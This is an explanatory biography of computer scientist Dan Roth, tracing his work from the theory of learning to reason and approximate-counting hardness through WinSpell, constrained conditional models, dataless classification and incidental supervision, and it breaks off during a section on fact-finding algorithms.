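# Dan Roth: a career in machine learning and language, from Harvard to Penn, Amazon and Oracle

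## Harvard and the theory of learning in order to reason (to 1997)

Dan Roth is an Israeli computer scientist who studies how machines learn, reason and understand language. He holds the Eduardo D. Glandt professorship in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania and is Chief AI Scientist at the software company Oracle. Much of his work concerns the relation between what a program learns from data and the conclusions it can then draw.

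In his curriculum vitae, Roth (2024) lists a mathematics degree from the Technion in Haifa in 1981, then nine years as an officer in a research and development unit of the Israeli army, where he eventually ran a project on intelligent real-time systems. At Harvard he earned a master's degree in computer science in 1992 and a doctorate in 1995. His adviser was Leslie Valiant, whose 1984 model defined success in machine learning mathematically. Roth stayed at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow until August 1995, then spent two years at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, with a few months back at Harvard in 1996.

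Roth's earliest papers in the bibliography of the Cognitive Computation Group, the research group he leads, are about shared memory in distributed computers and finding the largest rectangle that fits inside a polygon. He turned to reasoning in 1993 with a paper on how much computation a machine needs to draw conclusions.

### Knowledge bases and the cost of querying them

At the time, reasoning programs were usually designed to answer queries from a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules. In the simplest version, each fact is a variable that is either true or false, and the rules together make up one logical formula. The rule "if the alarm is on, the door is locked" becomes the clause "the alarm is off or the door is locked". An assignment describes one complete situation by giving every variable a value. A satisfying assignment, which logicians also call a model, breaks none of the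 rules. The knowledge base implies a query if the query is true in every satisfying assignment.

With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, about a million for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Deduction from a propositional formula is intractable, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (like n² or n³). A polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP, which means that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether P = NP is still an open question.

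One solution is to restrict the rules. A Horn clause has at most one variable without a "not" in front of it, which covers rules of the form "if this and this, then that". A program can test in linear time whether a set of Horn clauses has any satisfying assignment. Another solution, popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, was to compute a degree of belief instead of a certain answer. If all satisfying assignments are equally likely, the degree of belief in a query is the share of them in which the query is true, so the program has to count satisfying assignments.

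*On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) showed that using approximate reasoning to avoid computational difficulty mostly leads to harder problems. The full journal version followed in 1996. Its results on exact and approximate counting rest on different assumptions.

Counting satisfying assignments exactly is intractable even for Horn formulas and monotone formulas (those with no "not"), and it remains so when the clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. The problem is #P-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. Such a method would also imply P = NP. In contrast with deduction, counting is hard even for a monotone formula, which can be satisfied by making every variable true.

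For most of these restricted formulas, even approximating the count is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP. The same limit applies to randomised polynomial-time methods unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that such methods can solve with errors on one side only.

A standard argument shows why approximate counting helps so little. Suppose some pairs among n people refuse to sit together, and call a group peaceful if it contains no such pair. Finding the largest peaceful group is NP-hard. If each person has a variable and each quarrelling pair has the clause "not A or not B", the satisfying assignments are exactly the peaceful groups. These are Horn clauses with two variables each. Now replace each person with r copies who get on with one another but keep the original's quarrels. If the largest peaceful group had k people, every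 subset of their rk copies is peaceful, and the total number of peaceful groups is between 2^(rk) and 2^(rk+n). With r = n + 2, the possible counts for k and for k + 1 are at least a factor of four apart, so an estimate that is off by less than a factor of two determines k. A fast approximate counter would therefore solve the seating problem exactly.

Roth extended the results to several techniques then in use, including constraint satisfaction and Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities attached to the links. Exact inference in such networks is #P-complete and approximate inference is NP-hard. These results describe the worst case, so a program may still do well on the formulas people actually write, and Roth identified some restricted classes for which counting is easy. Chakraborty and colleagues later narrowed down what kind of approximation is worth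 having. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019), they argued that if a counter can call on an idealised solver for NP problems, one class of relaxation provably makes the task easier. This class requires only an estimate that is within a fixed factor of the truth with high probability.

### Learning to Reason

In his thesis, *Learning in Order to Reason*, Roth (1995) responded to the hardness results by asking how a program acquires its knowledge, and whether the way it does so could reduce the computation needed for reasoning. People cope with everyday situations quickly and flexibly, so a theory of common-sense reasoning that makes the task intractable probably starts from the wrong assumptions. The knowledge-base approach assumes that someone gives the program its knowledge as a formula.

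The tools came from Valiant's model of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner receives examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown source. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future examples from the same source. The data and computing time may grow only polynomially in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. The hypothesis is usually used only to classify new examples, whereas reasoning requires determining whether a statement holds in every situation that can occur.

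Khardon and Roth (1994) joined the two tasks in *Learning to Reason*. Roni Khardon was then working in the same Harvard laboratory as Roth.

1. There is a world, represented by a logical function f that is true of exactly the situations that can occur. The program does not have f.
2. For a limited grace period the program has access to the world through "oracles", the standard interfaces of learning theory. One supplies random examples of situations. Another answers membership queries ("can this situation occur?"). An equivalence oracle takes the program's current hypothesis and either confirms it or returns a situation on which it is wrong. The program may also get practice questions, with corrections.
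3. The access ends. Queries now arrive from a class fixed in advance, and for each one the program must decide in polynomial time whether f implies it.
4. In the exact version, success means the right answer to every query in the class. In the PAC version the program must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be right on every query that either has no exceptions or fails in more than a fraction ε of the situations drawn.

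The program does not have to reconstruct f. The gains come from letting it use a crude or partial representation of the world, provided that representation is good enough for the queries it will face.

A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows the PAC version at work. A program stores m random observations of animals in a nature reserve. To the query "if it is a bird, it flies" it answers "yes" if the statement holds in all m observations, and otherwise "no". Suppose the statement in fact fails in more than a fraction ε of situations. The chance that m independent observations all miss the exceptions is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). To push this below δ it is enough that

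m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that comes to 20 × 4.61 = 92.1, so 93 observations will do.

This bound covers one query, chosen before the observations are collected. If the program may face any of 1,000 queries, the chances of being misled add up, and the bound becomes (1/ε) ln(1000/δ), or 231 observations. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of queries. For all of the roughly 3.5 billion clauses over 20 variables (each variable appears plain, negated or not at all), 532 observations are enough, while the full list of assignments over those variables has more than a million entries.

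If the observations are accurate, a "no" from this program is always right, because the program has stored a counterexample, but a "yes" can be wrong. If flightless birds turn up in one observation out of a hundred, 93 observations will include none about 39 per cent of the time, and 231 will include none about 10 per cent of the time. The program then accepts a false generalisation without violating its guarantee, which does not cover exceptions rarer than ε. The guarantee also holds only for the source of the examples, so observations from a woodland reserve give no guarantee about birds on an Antarctic coast.

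### Choosing which situations to store

The main technical idea of the thesis is that a well-chosen set of examples can catch exceptions that random examples might miss. In *Reasoning with Models*, Khardon and Roth (1994) proved that every propositional knowledge base has a set of "characteristic models". These are satisfying assignments selected so that the knowledge base implies a query of the right kind if and only if the query holds in all of them. This equivalence is exact, with no error tolerance ε.

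For each clause in the formula, the method picks a reference assignment b that breaks the clause. It then stores the satisfying assignments closest to b, meaning that no other satisfying assignment differs from b in only some of the same places. Suppose a query is a single clause and one of the reference assignments b breaks it. If the knowledge base does not imply the query, some satisfying assignment y also breaks it. A clause fails only when all its parts are false, so y and b agree on every variable in the query. One of the stored assignments differs from b only in places where y does. It therefore also agrees with b on those variables and breaks the query, so the program is certain to find a counterexample if there is one.

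Their own example has four variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ or not x₄).

Of the 16 assignments, 12 satisfy the formula. The reference assignments 0000 and 1101 between them violate all three clauses, and the method stores seven assignments: 1000, 0100, 0011, 1100, 1111, 1001 and 0101. When asked whether at least one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ must be true, the program finds the counterexample 1000 and correctly answers "no". When asked whether x₁ and x₃ together imply x₂, it wrongly answers "yes", because all seven stored assignments satisfy the query. Two other assignments, 1010 and 1011, satisfy the formula but violate the query. The theorem does not apply to this query because neither reference assignment violates it. Adding 1010 as a third reference assignment, which requires storing one more model, corrects the mistake.

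So which queries are safe depends on the reference assignments. Khardon and Roth call a class of queries "common" if one polynomial-sized set of reference assignments works for every query in the class.

| Class of query | What each clause may contain | Reference assignments for n variables |
|---|---|---|
| Horn | At most one variable without "not" | n + 1 |
| Reversed Horn | At most one variable with "not" | n + 1 |
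| k-quasi-Horn | At most k variables without "not" | Polynomial in n for fixed k |
| Reversed k-quasi-Horn | At most k variables with "not" | Polynomial in n for fixed k |
| Log n CNF | On the order of log n variables, of either kind | Polynomial in n |

A query may also mix clauses from these classes. For answers to be quick, the stored set must also be small, and its size depends on the form of the knowledge base. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a list of clauses that must all hold. The same knowledge in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of cases, at least one of which must hold. The number of stored models is at most the number of reference assignments times the number of cases in the DNF. So if the knowledge base has a short DNF, exact answers to all common queries take polynomial time. If it also has a short CNF, exact answers to "relevant" queries, those that its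 own reference assignments cover, take polynomial time too.

This is easier than working from the formula because the program does not have to search for a situation in which the rules hold and the query fails, which is the intractable part of reasoning from clauses. The characteristic models are already the candidates, so the program only has to evaluate the query on each. Khardon and Roth state that they do not solve NP-complete problems this way. They change the form of the knowledge, and converting an arbitrary list of clauses into characteristic models can itself be hard.

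A short DNF already makes deduction easy, as they acknowledge, because a program can check the query case by case. But their method works whenever a short DNF exists, without having to find it, and sometimes works even when none exists. Take 100 variables in ten groups of ten, with the rule that in each group, if the first nine variables are all true, the tenth is true as well. The DNF has ten billion cases, while the set of characteristic models for Horn queries has 181 members. However, for any fixed set of reference assignments, some knowledge bases need exponentially many characteristic models.

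Learning can supply the characteristic models that the conversion cannot. An algorithm by Nader Bshouty, whose theory of Boolean functions underlies the construction, builds them directly from membership and equivalence queries. A program that learns this way never stores the awkward formula. Khardon and Roth could therefore show that learning and reasoning together can be easier than either alone. They gave a Learning to Reason algorithm for a class of knowledge bases that has no known efficient reasoning method when written as formulas, and another for a class that nobody knew how to learn in the traditional sense.

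This approach needs strong oracles. Answering an equivalence query requires someone who can compare the program's whole picture of the world with the truth, and few real settings offer that. Random examples can replace the equivalence oracle, but they bring back the error tolerance ε, so the program may again be wrong about rare exceptions.

### Reasoning with incomplete information

The last part of the thesis deals with conclusions that people draw and then withdraw. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but take it back when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact can never cancel a valid deduction, so researchers had built a series of "default" logics that do. Roth (1995), in *Learning to Reason: The Non-Monotonic Case*, instead treated the problem as one of learning. He moved to a generalised domain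 and proved that the representations he needed there are concise and that a program can learn them efficiently. In the thesis he claims that this approach avoids many of the representational problems of default logics.

A program may also receive incomplete information while it is still learning. For example, an observer might note a bird's colour and size but never see whether it can fly. In *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, a journal paper that grew out of 1995 conference work, Khardon and Roth (1999) studied learners that receive only such partial assignments, under several interpretations of a missing value. They found a trade-off between what a program can learn, how strong its oracles must be, and the range of queries it can guarantee to answer correctly.

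## Twenty years at Illinois: language tools, fellowships and journals (1997–2017)

Roth started as an assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in July 1997, according to his curriculum vitae, though some biographies give 1998. He became an associate professor in 2002, a full professor in 2006 and Founder Professor of Engineering in January 2016, and left in May 2017. His first National Science Foundation grant at Illinois, in 1998, was for learning to perform "knowledge intensive inferences", a subject close to that of his thesis. By 2000 he held the foundation's early-career award for a project on learning concepts, with applications to natural language.

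Text offered a practical substitute for the strong oracles of Learning to Reason. Carefully edited newspaper text provides much weaker supervision than those oracles, but it is available, and every sentence is an example of which words belong in which context.

### Winnow and the SNoW learner

Roth's work on language started with spelling, shortly before he came to Illinois. Spell checkers in the 1990s looked each word up in a list, so they accepted "a peace of cake". *A Winnow-Based Approach to Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, which Roth wrote with Andrew Golding of a Mitsubishi Electric research laboratory, cites an estimate that such real-word errors make up between 25 per cent and more than half of all spelling errors. The two published a first version of the paper in 1996.

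They treated the task as choosing a word from a "confusion set" such as {weather, whether}. The program describes each context by the words within ten places of the target and short patterns right next to it. "Cloudy" nearby suggests "weather", while "to" and a verb immediately afterwards suggest "whether". Some confusion sets have more than 10,000 of these features, but only a few matter for any one word.

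Winnow, an algorithm that Nick Littlestone published in 1988, suits this situation. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present in a sentence, and accepts the word if the total is above a threshold, which Golding and Roth set at 1. The weights change only after a mistake. If Winnow wrongly rejected a word, it multiplies the weights of the features present by 1.5, and if it wrongly accepted one, by a fixed number between 0.5 and 0.9.

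Suppose four features are present, each with the starting weight of 0.1. The total is 0.4, so the program rejects the word. If that is wrong, the program multiplies the four weights by 1.5, which raises their total to 0.6. Two more such mistakes raise it to 0.9 and then 1.35, and the program accepts. It multiplies the weights of features that appear only by chance down about as often as up. The limit on Winnow's mistakes grows in proportion to the number of features that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number, so thousands of useless features do little harm.

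The full program, WinSpell, ran five copies of Winnow for each word with different settings and gave more weight to the copies that had made fewer mistakes. Its design drew heavily on a large learning network that Valiant had proposed in 1994. Golding and Roth trained WinSpell on 80 per cent of the Brown corpus, a million words of American English, and tested it on the rest with 21 confusion sets. It chose the right word in 96.4 per cent of 4,336 cases, compared with 93.8 per cent for BaySpell, one of the best statistical methods of the time, and 74.8 per cent for always guessing the more common word.

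When both programs had only a pruned list of features, the scores were 93.7 and 93.0 per cent, so most of WinSpell's lead came from rare features that earlier methods discarded. Accuracy fell on text from a different source, as expected from the PAC guarantee. WinSpell recovered when it also kept learning from the new text, including its spelling errors.

Roth (1998) made this into a general approach in *Learning to Resolve Natural Language Ambiguities*. He showed that several popular methods were all ways of finding a linear separator, meaning a weighted sum of features that the program compares with a threshold. A simple Bayesian classifier, for example, multiplies probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each method relied on its own assumptions about the data, and Roth argued for dropping them and looking directly for a good separator. His program, SNoW, did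 this with a sparse network of linear separators trained with Winnow. Roth reported that it matched or beat the other methods tried on spelling correction, part-of-speech tagging and deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In *Learning in Natural Language*, Roth (2000) explained the field's main learning methods by a single principle related to PAC learning.

### Constrained conditional models

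A classifier like SNoW makes one decision at a time, whereas understanding a sentence takes many decisions that have to fit together. Suppose a program reads a sentence with two names, A and B, and has three separately trained classifiers (the scores are invented):

| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| What is A? | Person 0.45 | Place 0.55 |
| What is B? | Person 0.10 | Place 0.90 |
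| How are they related? | A was born in B 0.80 | No relation 0.20 |

Choosing the highest-scoring option in each row gives 0.55 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.25, and the program reports that a place was born in a place. A rule that only a person can be born somewhere, and only in a place, excludes this result. The two sensible alternatives are to drop the relation, which gives 0.55 + 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.65, or to keep it and label A a person, which gives 0.45 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.15. The second is the highest total that obeys the rule, so the program labels A a person, using the evidence about the relation to correct its mistake about the name.

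A constrained conditional model does this in general. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, define its output as the y that maximises

w·φ(x, y) − Σₖ ρₖ dₖ(x, y).

The input is x, and y is a complete set of labels for it. The features φ(x, y) describe how the two fit together, and the program learns their weights w from data. For each rule k, dₖ measures how badly y breaks the rule and ρₖ is the penalty. An infinite penalty makes a rule absolute, while a finite one allows exceptions, as in "jazz was born in New Orleans". In the example above, a penalty below 0.1 would leave A as a place, because 2.25 minus the penalty would still be more than 2.15.

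Trying every combination soon becomes hopeless. A sentence with five names has 20 ordered pairs, and if each pair can have any of six labels there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ combinations, before the program has decided what the names are. The usual method is to write the problem as an integer linear program, in which a solver maximises a weighted sum of whole-number variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each possible label gets a variable that is 1 if the program chooses it and 0 if not. For the example, the solver maximises

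0.45 A_person + 0.55 A_place + 0.10 B_person + 0.90 B_place + 0.80 born + 0.20 none,

where each pair of options must add up to 1. The rule becomes two inequalities, born ≤ A_person and born ≤ B_place, so "born" can be 1 only if both of the others are.

In 2004, Roth and Yih tested the idea on news text in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*. They used 1,437 sentences containing 5,336 names, and each sentence had at least one of five relations. They gave the program the start and end of each name, and it had to identify the name's type and its relations to the other names. Of the 19,048 ordered pairs of names, 17,007 had no relation.

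They compared four set-ups. The first used separate classifiers. The second was a pipeline, then standard practice, which labels the names first and passes those labels to the relation classifier. The third took the outputs of the separate classifiers and found the best combination that obeyed the rules, with no further training. The fourth gave each classifier the true answers to the other's task, to see the most such information could help. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

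| Label | Separate | Pipeline | Joint, with rules | True labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 94.2 |
| Organisation | 89.1 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 94.4 |
| Location | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 90.8 |
| Located in | 48.2 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Works for | 46.4 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Organisation based in | 50.6 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Lives in | 48.3 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 58.8 |
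| Killed | 77.6 | 79.6 | 81.7 | 78.2 |

Joint inference beat both realistic alternatives in every row, though some of the gains are small. For relations, nearly all the improvement was in precision. Precision for "works for" rose from 51.6 per cent with separate classifiers to 72.9 per cent with joint inference, while recall fell from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent. The rules mostly removed false relations and did little to find missing ones.

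Roth and Yih put more weight on coherence. When separate classifiers or a pipeline got a relation right, they had still mislabelled at least one of the names involved in 5 to 25 per cent of cases. Joint inference never did this, because its rules prevent it. Roth and Yih also tried giving the already trained program the fact that somebody in the sentence had killed somebody. The program then only had to find the pair, and F1 for "killed" rose to 86.2. Part of that gain comes from an easier task, since the test left out all the sentences with no killing in them.

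Integer linear programming is NP-hard in general, so Roth still faced the computational hardness he had written about in the 1990s. Solvers often start with an easier version of the problem that allows fractions. If the best solution to that version has only whole numbers, it is also the best solution to the original. This happened in every one of thousands of cases. Roth and Yih had no proof that it always would, but they suggested that the problem's structure was close to one that guarantees whole-number solutions.

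Chang and colleagues separate rules from features for practical reasons. They concede that the distinction is "neither obvious nor natural" and sometimes comes down to notation, since a program could treat a rule as another feature and learn its weight. But a model may have thousands of features and only about ten rules. Learning a rule such as "these two labels never appear in the same document" would require a separate weight for every pair of positions, and plenty of labelled examples to teach the program something its designer already knows. People can also add rules to a finished system without retraining it. Rules do slow inference, because the fast methods for labelling sequences assume that each label depends only on its neighbours. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising partial answers and may miss the best one.

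### Classifying text from the names of the categories

Besides rules, another way to get by with fewer labelled examples was to use the meaning of the labels. A standard text classifier treats "baseball" and "hockey" as arbitrary codes and has to learn from examples what belongs under each. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, pointed out that people don't need examples for this because they know what the words mean. Their method, dataless classification, gets a rough version of that knowledge from Wikipedia.

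The program treats every Wikipedia article as a concept and represents a text as a list of numbers, one for each article, showing how strongly the text's words are associated with that article. Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Shaul Markovitch had developed this representation to measure how closely two texts are related. The program computes this list for the document and for each category name, then picks the category whose list is closest to the document's. It can therefore label a post about pitchers and innings "baseball" even if the post doesn't contain that word.

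The label names do not have to be perfect. Suppose each category has an ideal centre, and every document is closer to its own centre than to any other by at least a margin γ. Then the list for each label name can be up to γ/2 away from its category's ideal centre without changing any decision.

On ten tasks that each involved sorting posts between two internet newsgroups, the dataless method was right 85.3 per cent of the time. A standard classifier with ten labelled examples got 71.7 per cent, and matching on the words of the label alone got 65.7. When the program also trained on unlabelled posts, its best version reached 92.7 per cent, about the same as a classifier with 100 labelled examples (92.4). A word-based classifier that learned to tell baseball from hockey on Yahoo! Answers scored only 60 per cent on newsgroup posts, while the dataless method scored 94 and 96 per cent on the two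 collections.

Most of these choices were easy, such as motorcycles against Microsoft Windows, but telling Christianity from religion in general proved hard. The researchers also rewrote the newsgroup names by hand, turning "mac" into "macintosh apple", for example, which added some human knowledge about the categories. *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* (Song and Roth, 2014) reported an F1 of 0.837 with no labelled documents in a harder test with a hierarchy of categories. A supervised method scored 0.825 with 1,000 labelled documents and 0.866 with 2,000.

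The 2008 paper was one of the first on zero-shot learning in language processing, and some biographies of Roth call it the first. Zero-shot learning means handling categories for which the program has been given no labelled examples, as dataless classification does. Whether the paper was first depends on how narrowly the term is defined. Andrew McCallum and Kamal Nigam had trained text classifiers from a few keywords and unlabelled documents in 1999, and search engines had long ranked documents by their similarity to a typed phrase. The 2008 method went further by accepting new category names without any training documents. Song and Roth credit it with the first observation that understanding the labels can replace labelled data, but that is the group's account of its own work.

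### Two competitions and a company

The annual Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) runs a shared task, in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on unseen text. The 2005 task was semantic role labelling, or working out who did what to whom. In "Mary sold the car to John", a system should identify the seller, the thing sold and the buyer. The Illinois system came first of 19 with an F1 of 77.92, less than a point ahead of the runner-up. The ACL Wiki's *Semantic Role Labeling (State of the art)* describes it as "SNoW, ILP", meaning that it added an integer linear program to SNoW, the learner from the 1990s.

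The solver combined candidate answers from several grammatical analyses of each sentence and enforced rules, such as not letting two roles of the same verb overlap. The four best systems all combined several analyses, so it is unclear from the ranking alone how much the rules contributed. The system scored 79.4 on newspaper text like its training data but only 67.8 on more varied writing, where every other team's score also dropped.

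The second win came in 2013, on correcting the grammar of people learning English. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes a test on 50 new essays by students in Singapore, covering five kinds of error: articles, prepositions, noun number, verb form and subject–verb agreement. The errors interact, so changing "effect" to "effects" in "some bad effect which is brought by the new technology" means that "is" must become "are".

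Illinois scored an F1 of 31.20, ahead of the second team's 25.01. Roth's curriculum vitae gives the number of systems as 19, but Ng and colleagues list 17, as does the Cognitive Computation Group's own paper on the system. Illinois found fewer than a quarter of the errors, and under half of its corrections matched the examiner's. It did best on noun number (44.3) and was very weak on prepositions (7.2). Accepting alternative corrections that the teams proposed afterwards raised its overall score to 42.14. The organisers advise against using those figures for comparison, because the teams that proposed alternatives, including Illinois, tended to gain the most. By then the system used other simple classifiers instead of Winnow.

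The group also released its tools for others to use. According to Robertson (2017), numerous researchers and some companies used its programs to categorise text, analyse its meaning and "wikify" it, or link phrases to the right Wikipedia pages. In 2012 Roth co-founded NexLP, a Chicago company that applied language processing to legal and compliance work, and became its chief scientist. Reveal, which makes software for searching electronic records in lawsuits, bought NexLP in August 2020.

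### Fellowships and editorial posts

Four societies made Roth a fellow during these years, beginning with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2009. His citation honours "significant contributions to the foundations of machine learning and inference" and "learning-centered solutions to natural language problems" (Illinois Experts, *AAAI Fellow*). AAAI's announcement lists him among the new fellows with William Cohen and Andrew McCallum. The title recognises sustained work over a decade or more (Komlanc, 2009, *Roth elected Fellow of AAAI*).

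The Association for Computing Machinery then named Roth a fellow in 2011, according to his curriculum vitae. He dates his Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) fellowship to 2012, but Moone (2013), in *Roth Named Fellow of the Association of Computational Linguistics*, calls him a 2013 fellow. The ACL cited his "significant contributions to machine learning and inference in natural language processing". Ahlberg (2016), in *Roth One of Six Illinois Faculty Elected AAAS Fellows*, confirms 2014 as the year of the last of his four fellowships, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

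Roth was also programme chair of CoNLL in 2002 and programme co-chair of the annual meetings of the ACL in 2003 and AAAI in 2011. Computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences, where programme chairs recruit the reviewers and make the final decisions on which papers to accept.

Roth was an action editor for the *Machine Learning Journal* from 2004 to 2011, picking reviewers for papers, reading their reports and deciding whether to accept a paper, reject it or ask for changes. He also served on the journal's editorial board before and after that period. He joined the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2004, was an associate editor from 2006 to 2010 and became associate editor-in-chief in January 2013. As editor-in-chief from January 2015 to February 2017, he was responsible for how the journal assigned papers to editors and for the standards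 they applied.

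## Penn, Amazon and Oracle (2017–2026)

Roth moved to the University of Pennsylvania in May 2017 as Eduardo D. Glandt Distinguished Professor and kept an adjunct post at Illinois. The same year he won the John McCarthy Award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The award is for mid-career researchers, typically 15 to 25 years after their doctorate, with a major record of research in the field. Roth was its third winner, after Bart Selman and Moshe Tennenholtz. IJCAI (2017) credits him with "major conceptual and theoretical advances" in modelling language understanding, machine learning and reasoning.

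Penn's engineering school later gave him its Heilmeier Award for faculty research, for "pioneering work using natural language text to extract facts, narratives and translations". The school lists him as the winner for 2019–20, and his curriculum vitae dates the award to 2020.

### Learning from signals that already exist

Roth (2017), in *Incidental Supervision*, argued that researchers will never have enough hand-labelled data to train a model for every language task. Crowdsourcing helps with simple labels, but an expert may need five minutes to write out the formal meaning of one sentence. He proposed learning from weak signals that exist in data for other reasons. Some of his work at Illinois had already done this. WinSpell learned from text that editors had corrected for their readers, and dataless classification sorted newsgroup posts using an encyclopedia written for other purposes.

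One of his examples is learning how to write foreign names in Russian. The usual method needs a long list of names in both alphabets, which does not exist for many pairs of languages. But English and Russian news services cover the same events, so mentions of "Hussein" rise and fall on about the same days in both languages. Mentions of "Iraq" follow a similar pattern, so a program combines timing with other weak signals, such as whether the two words sound alike.

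Feedback on results can also replace labels. With "response driven learning", which Roth and three colleagues introduced in 2010, a program can learn to translate questions into database queries by being told whether the database returned the right answer. Any user can make that yes-or-no judgement, whereas writing the correct query for each training question takes an expert.

A later project at Penn taught a program how long everyday events last. Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*, started from BERT, a neural network that Google had trained to fill in missing words. News text contains many phrases such as "Jack rested for 2 hours before the speech". The researchers used rules to find these phrases. In this example, they removed "for 2 hours" and trained the network to predict "hours" from the remaining words. The rules produced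 25 million examples covering durations, frequencies and typical times, and the researchers used 4.3 million of them to keep the categories balanced.

People rarely write down obvious facts, such as that opening a door took three seconds, though they may well report that it took an hour. Zhou and colleagues therefore also collected indirect evidence. For example, "I opened my door during the fire alarm" shows that opening a door takes no longer than an alarm. They gave extra weight to rare units, since "seconds" appeared about a tenth as often as "years", and designed the training to penalize small errors less than large ones.

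| Test | BERT | Their model, TacoLM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration: average number of units away from the right one (lower is better) | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Does the event last more or less than a day? (accuracy, %) | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Is one event part of another? (F1 for parent–child pairs) | 40.6 | 48.5 |
| Questions about duration (exact match, %) | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| Questions about the order of events (exact match, %) | 36.5 | 35.1 |

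On the duration test, BERT reached only 1.21 when the researchers gave it the same news text without their special training, so most of the improvement came from how they used the signal. But that simpler version did better than TacoLM at guessing the time of day and the month. The news test had only 300 events. For the test on events longer or shorter than a day, both models also trained on 1,248 hand-labelled events, so the incidental signal supplemented the human labels there.

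Roth distinguishes incidental supervision from "distant supervision", in which rules label a training set automatically and a standard learner then trains on it. With incidental supervision, a complete training set may never exist. TacoLM is a borderline case, because its rules produce a labelled training set.

*Zero-Shot Open Entity Typing as Type-Compatible Grounding* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) fits the definition better. It describes a program that decides what kind of thing a name refers to, even if the program has never seen the name. For an unknown football player, the program looks for Wikipedia entries that appear in similar sentences, finds that most are athletes, and labels the name as an athlete. It needs no labelled examples for the task, and a user can add a new category by defining it in terms of existing ones. It was competitive with trained systems on the kind of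 text they had learned from, and beat them on other kinds.

### Which sources to believe

Signals taken from the web are only as reliable as the people who wrote them. Roth had worked on this problem at Illinois with his student Jeff Pasternack. When sources disagree, a simple vote ignores the fact that some deserve more weight than others, and often nobody knows in advance which ones. A "fact-finder" estimates the trustworthiness of sources and the believability of their claims together, using each to estimate the other.

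Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, tested several such programs. The simplest, Sums, repeats two steps:

1. The trust score of each source becomes the sum of the belief scores of its claims.
2. The belief score of each claim becomes the sum of the trust scores of its sources.

After each step the program divides the scores by the largest one, to stop them growing without limit.

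Suppose three people write about a museum. Ann writes that it opened in 1901 and that Lee designed it. Ben writes that it opened in 1911 and that Park designed it. Cal mentions only the architect, and names Lee. A vote on the opening year is a tie. Sums starts every claim at 0.5 and gives these scores:

| Round | Trust in Ann | Trust in Ben | Trust in Cal | Belief in 1901 | Belief in 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
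| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Cal agrees with Ann about the architect, which raises her score and breaks the tie on the year. The scores are not probabilities, though. If the program keeps running, Ben's score shrinks towards zero, even though he lost only one vote, by two to one.

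Sums also favours sources that make many claims, even if most are wrong. Pasternack and Roth proposed three alternatives, including Investment, in which each source divides its trust equally among its claims and earns a return on those that other sources also back. They tested the methods on 308 populations of US cities for which Wikipedia's editors had entered conflicting figures. A simple vote, choosing the figure that appeared in the most revisions, was right 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent for Sums and 88.0 per cent for Investment. Another of their new methods did worse than the vote, at 80.2 per cent.

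They then let the user add background knowledge, much as Roth and Yih had added rules to classifiers. This time each claim could have any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, instead of an NP-hard integer program.

Suppose the user knows that Tom is older than John. The fact-finder's scores for Tom's age are 7 for "30" and 3 for "40", and its scores for John's age are 4 for "25" and 6 for "35". As shares, these are 0.7 and 0.3 for Tom, and 0.4 and 0.6 for John. If Tom is 30, John must be 25, so the belief that John is 25 has to be at least as high as the belief that Tom is 30. The program can lower Tom's 0.7 or raise John's 0.4, and it makes whichever change overrides fewer votes. Here it raises the belief that John is 25 to 0.7, so John's most likely age changes from 35 to 25.

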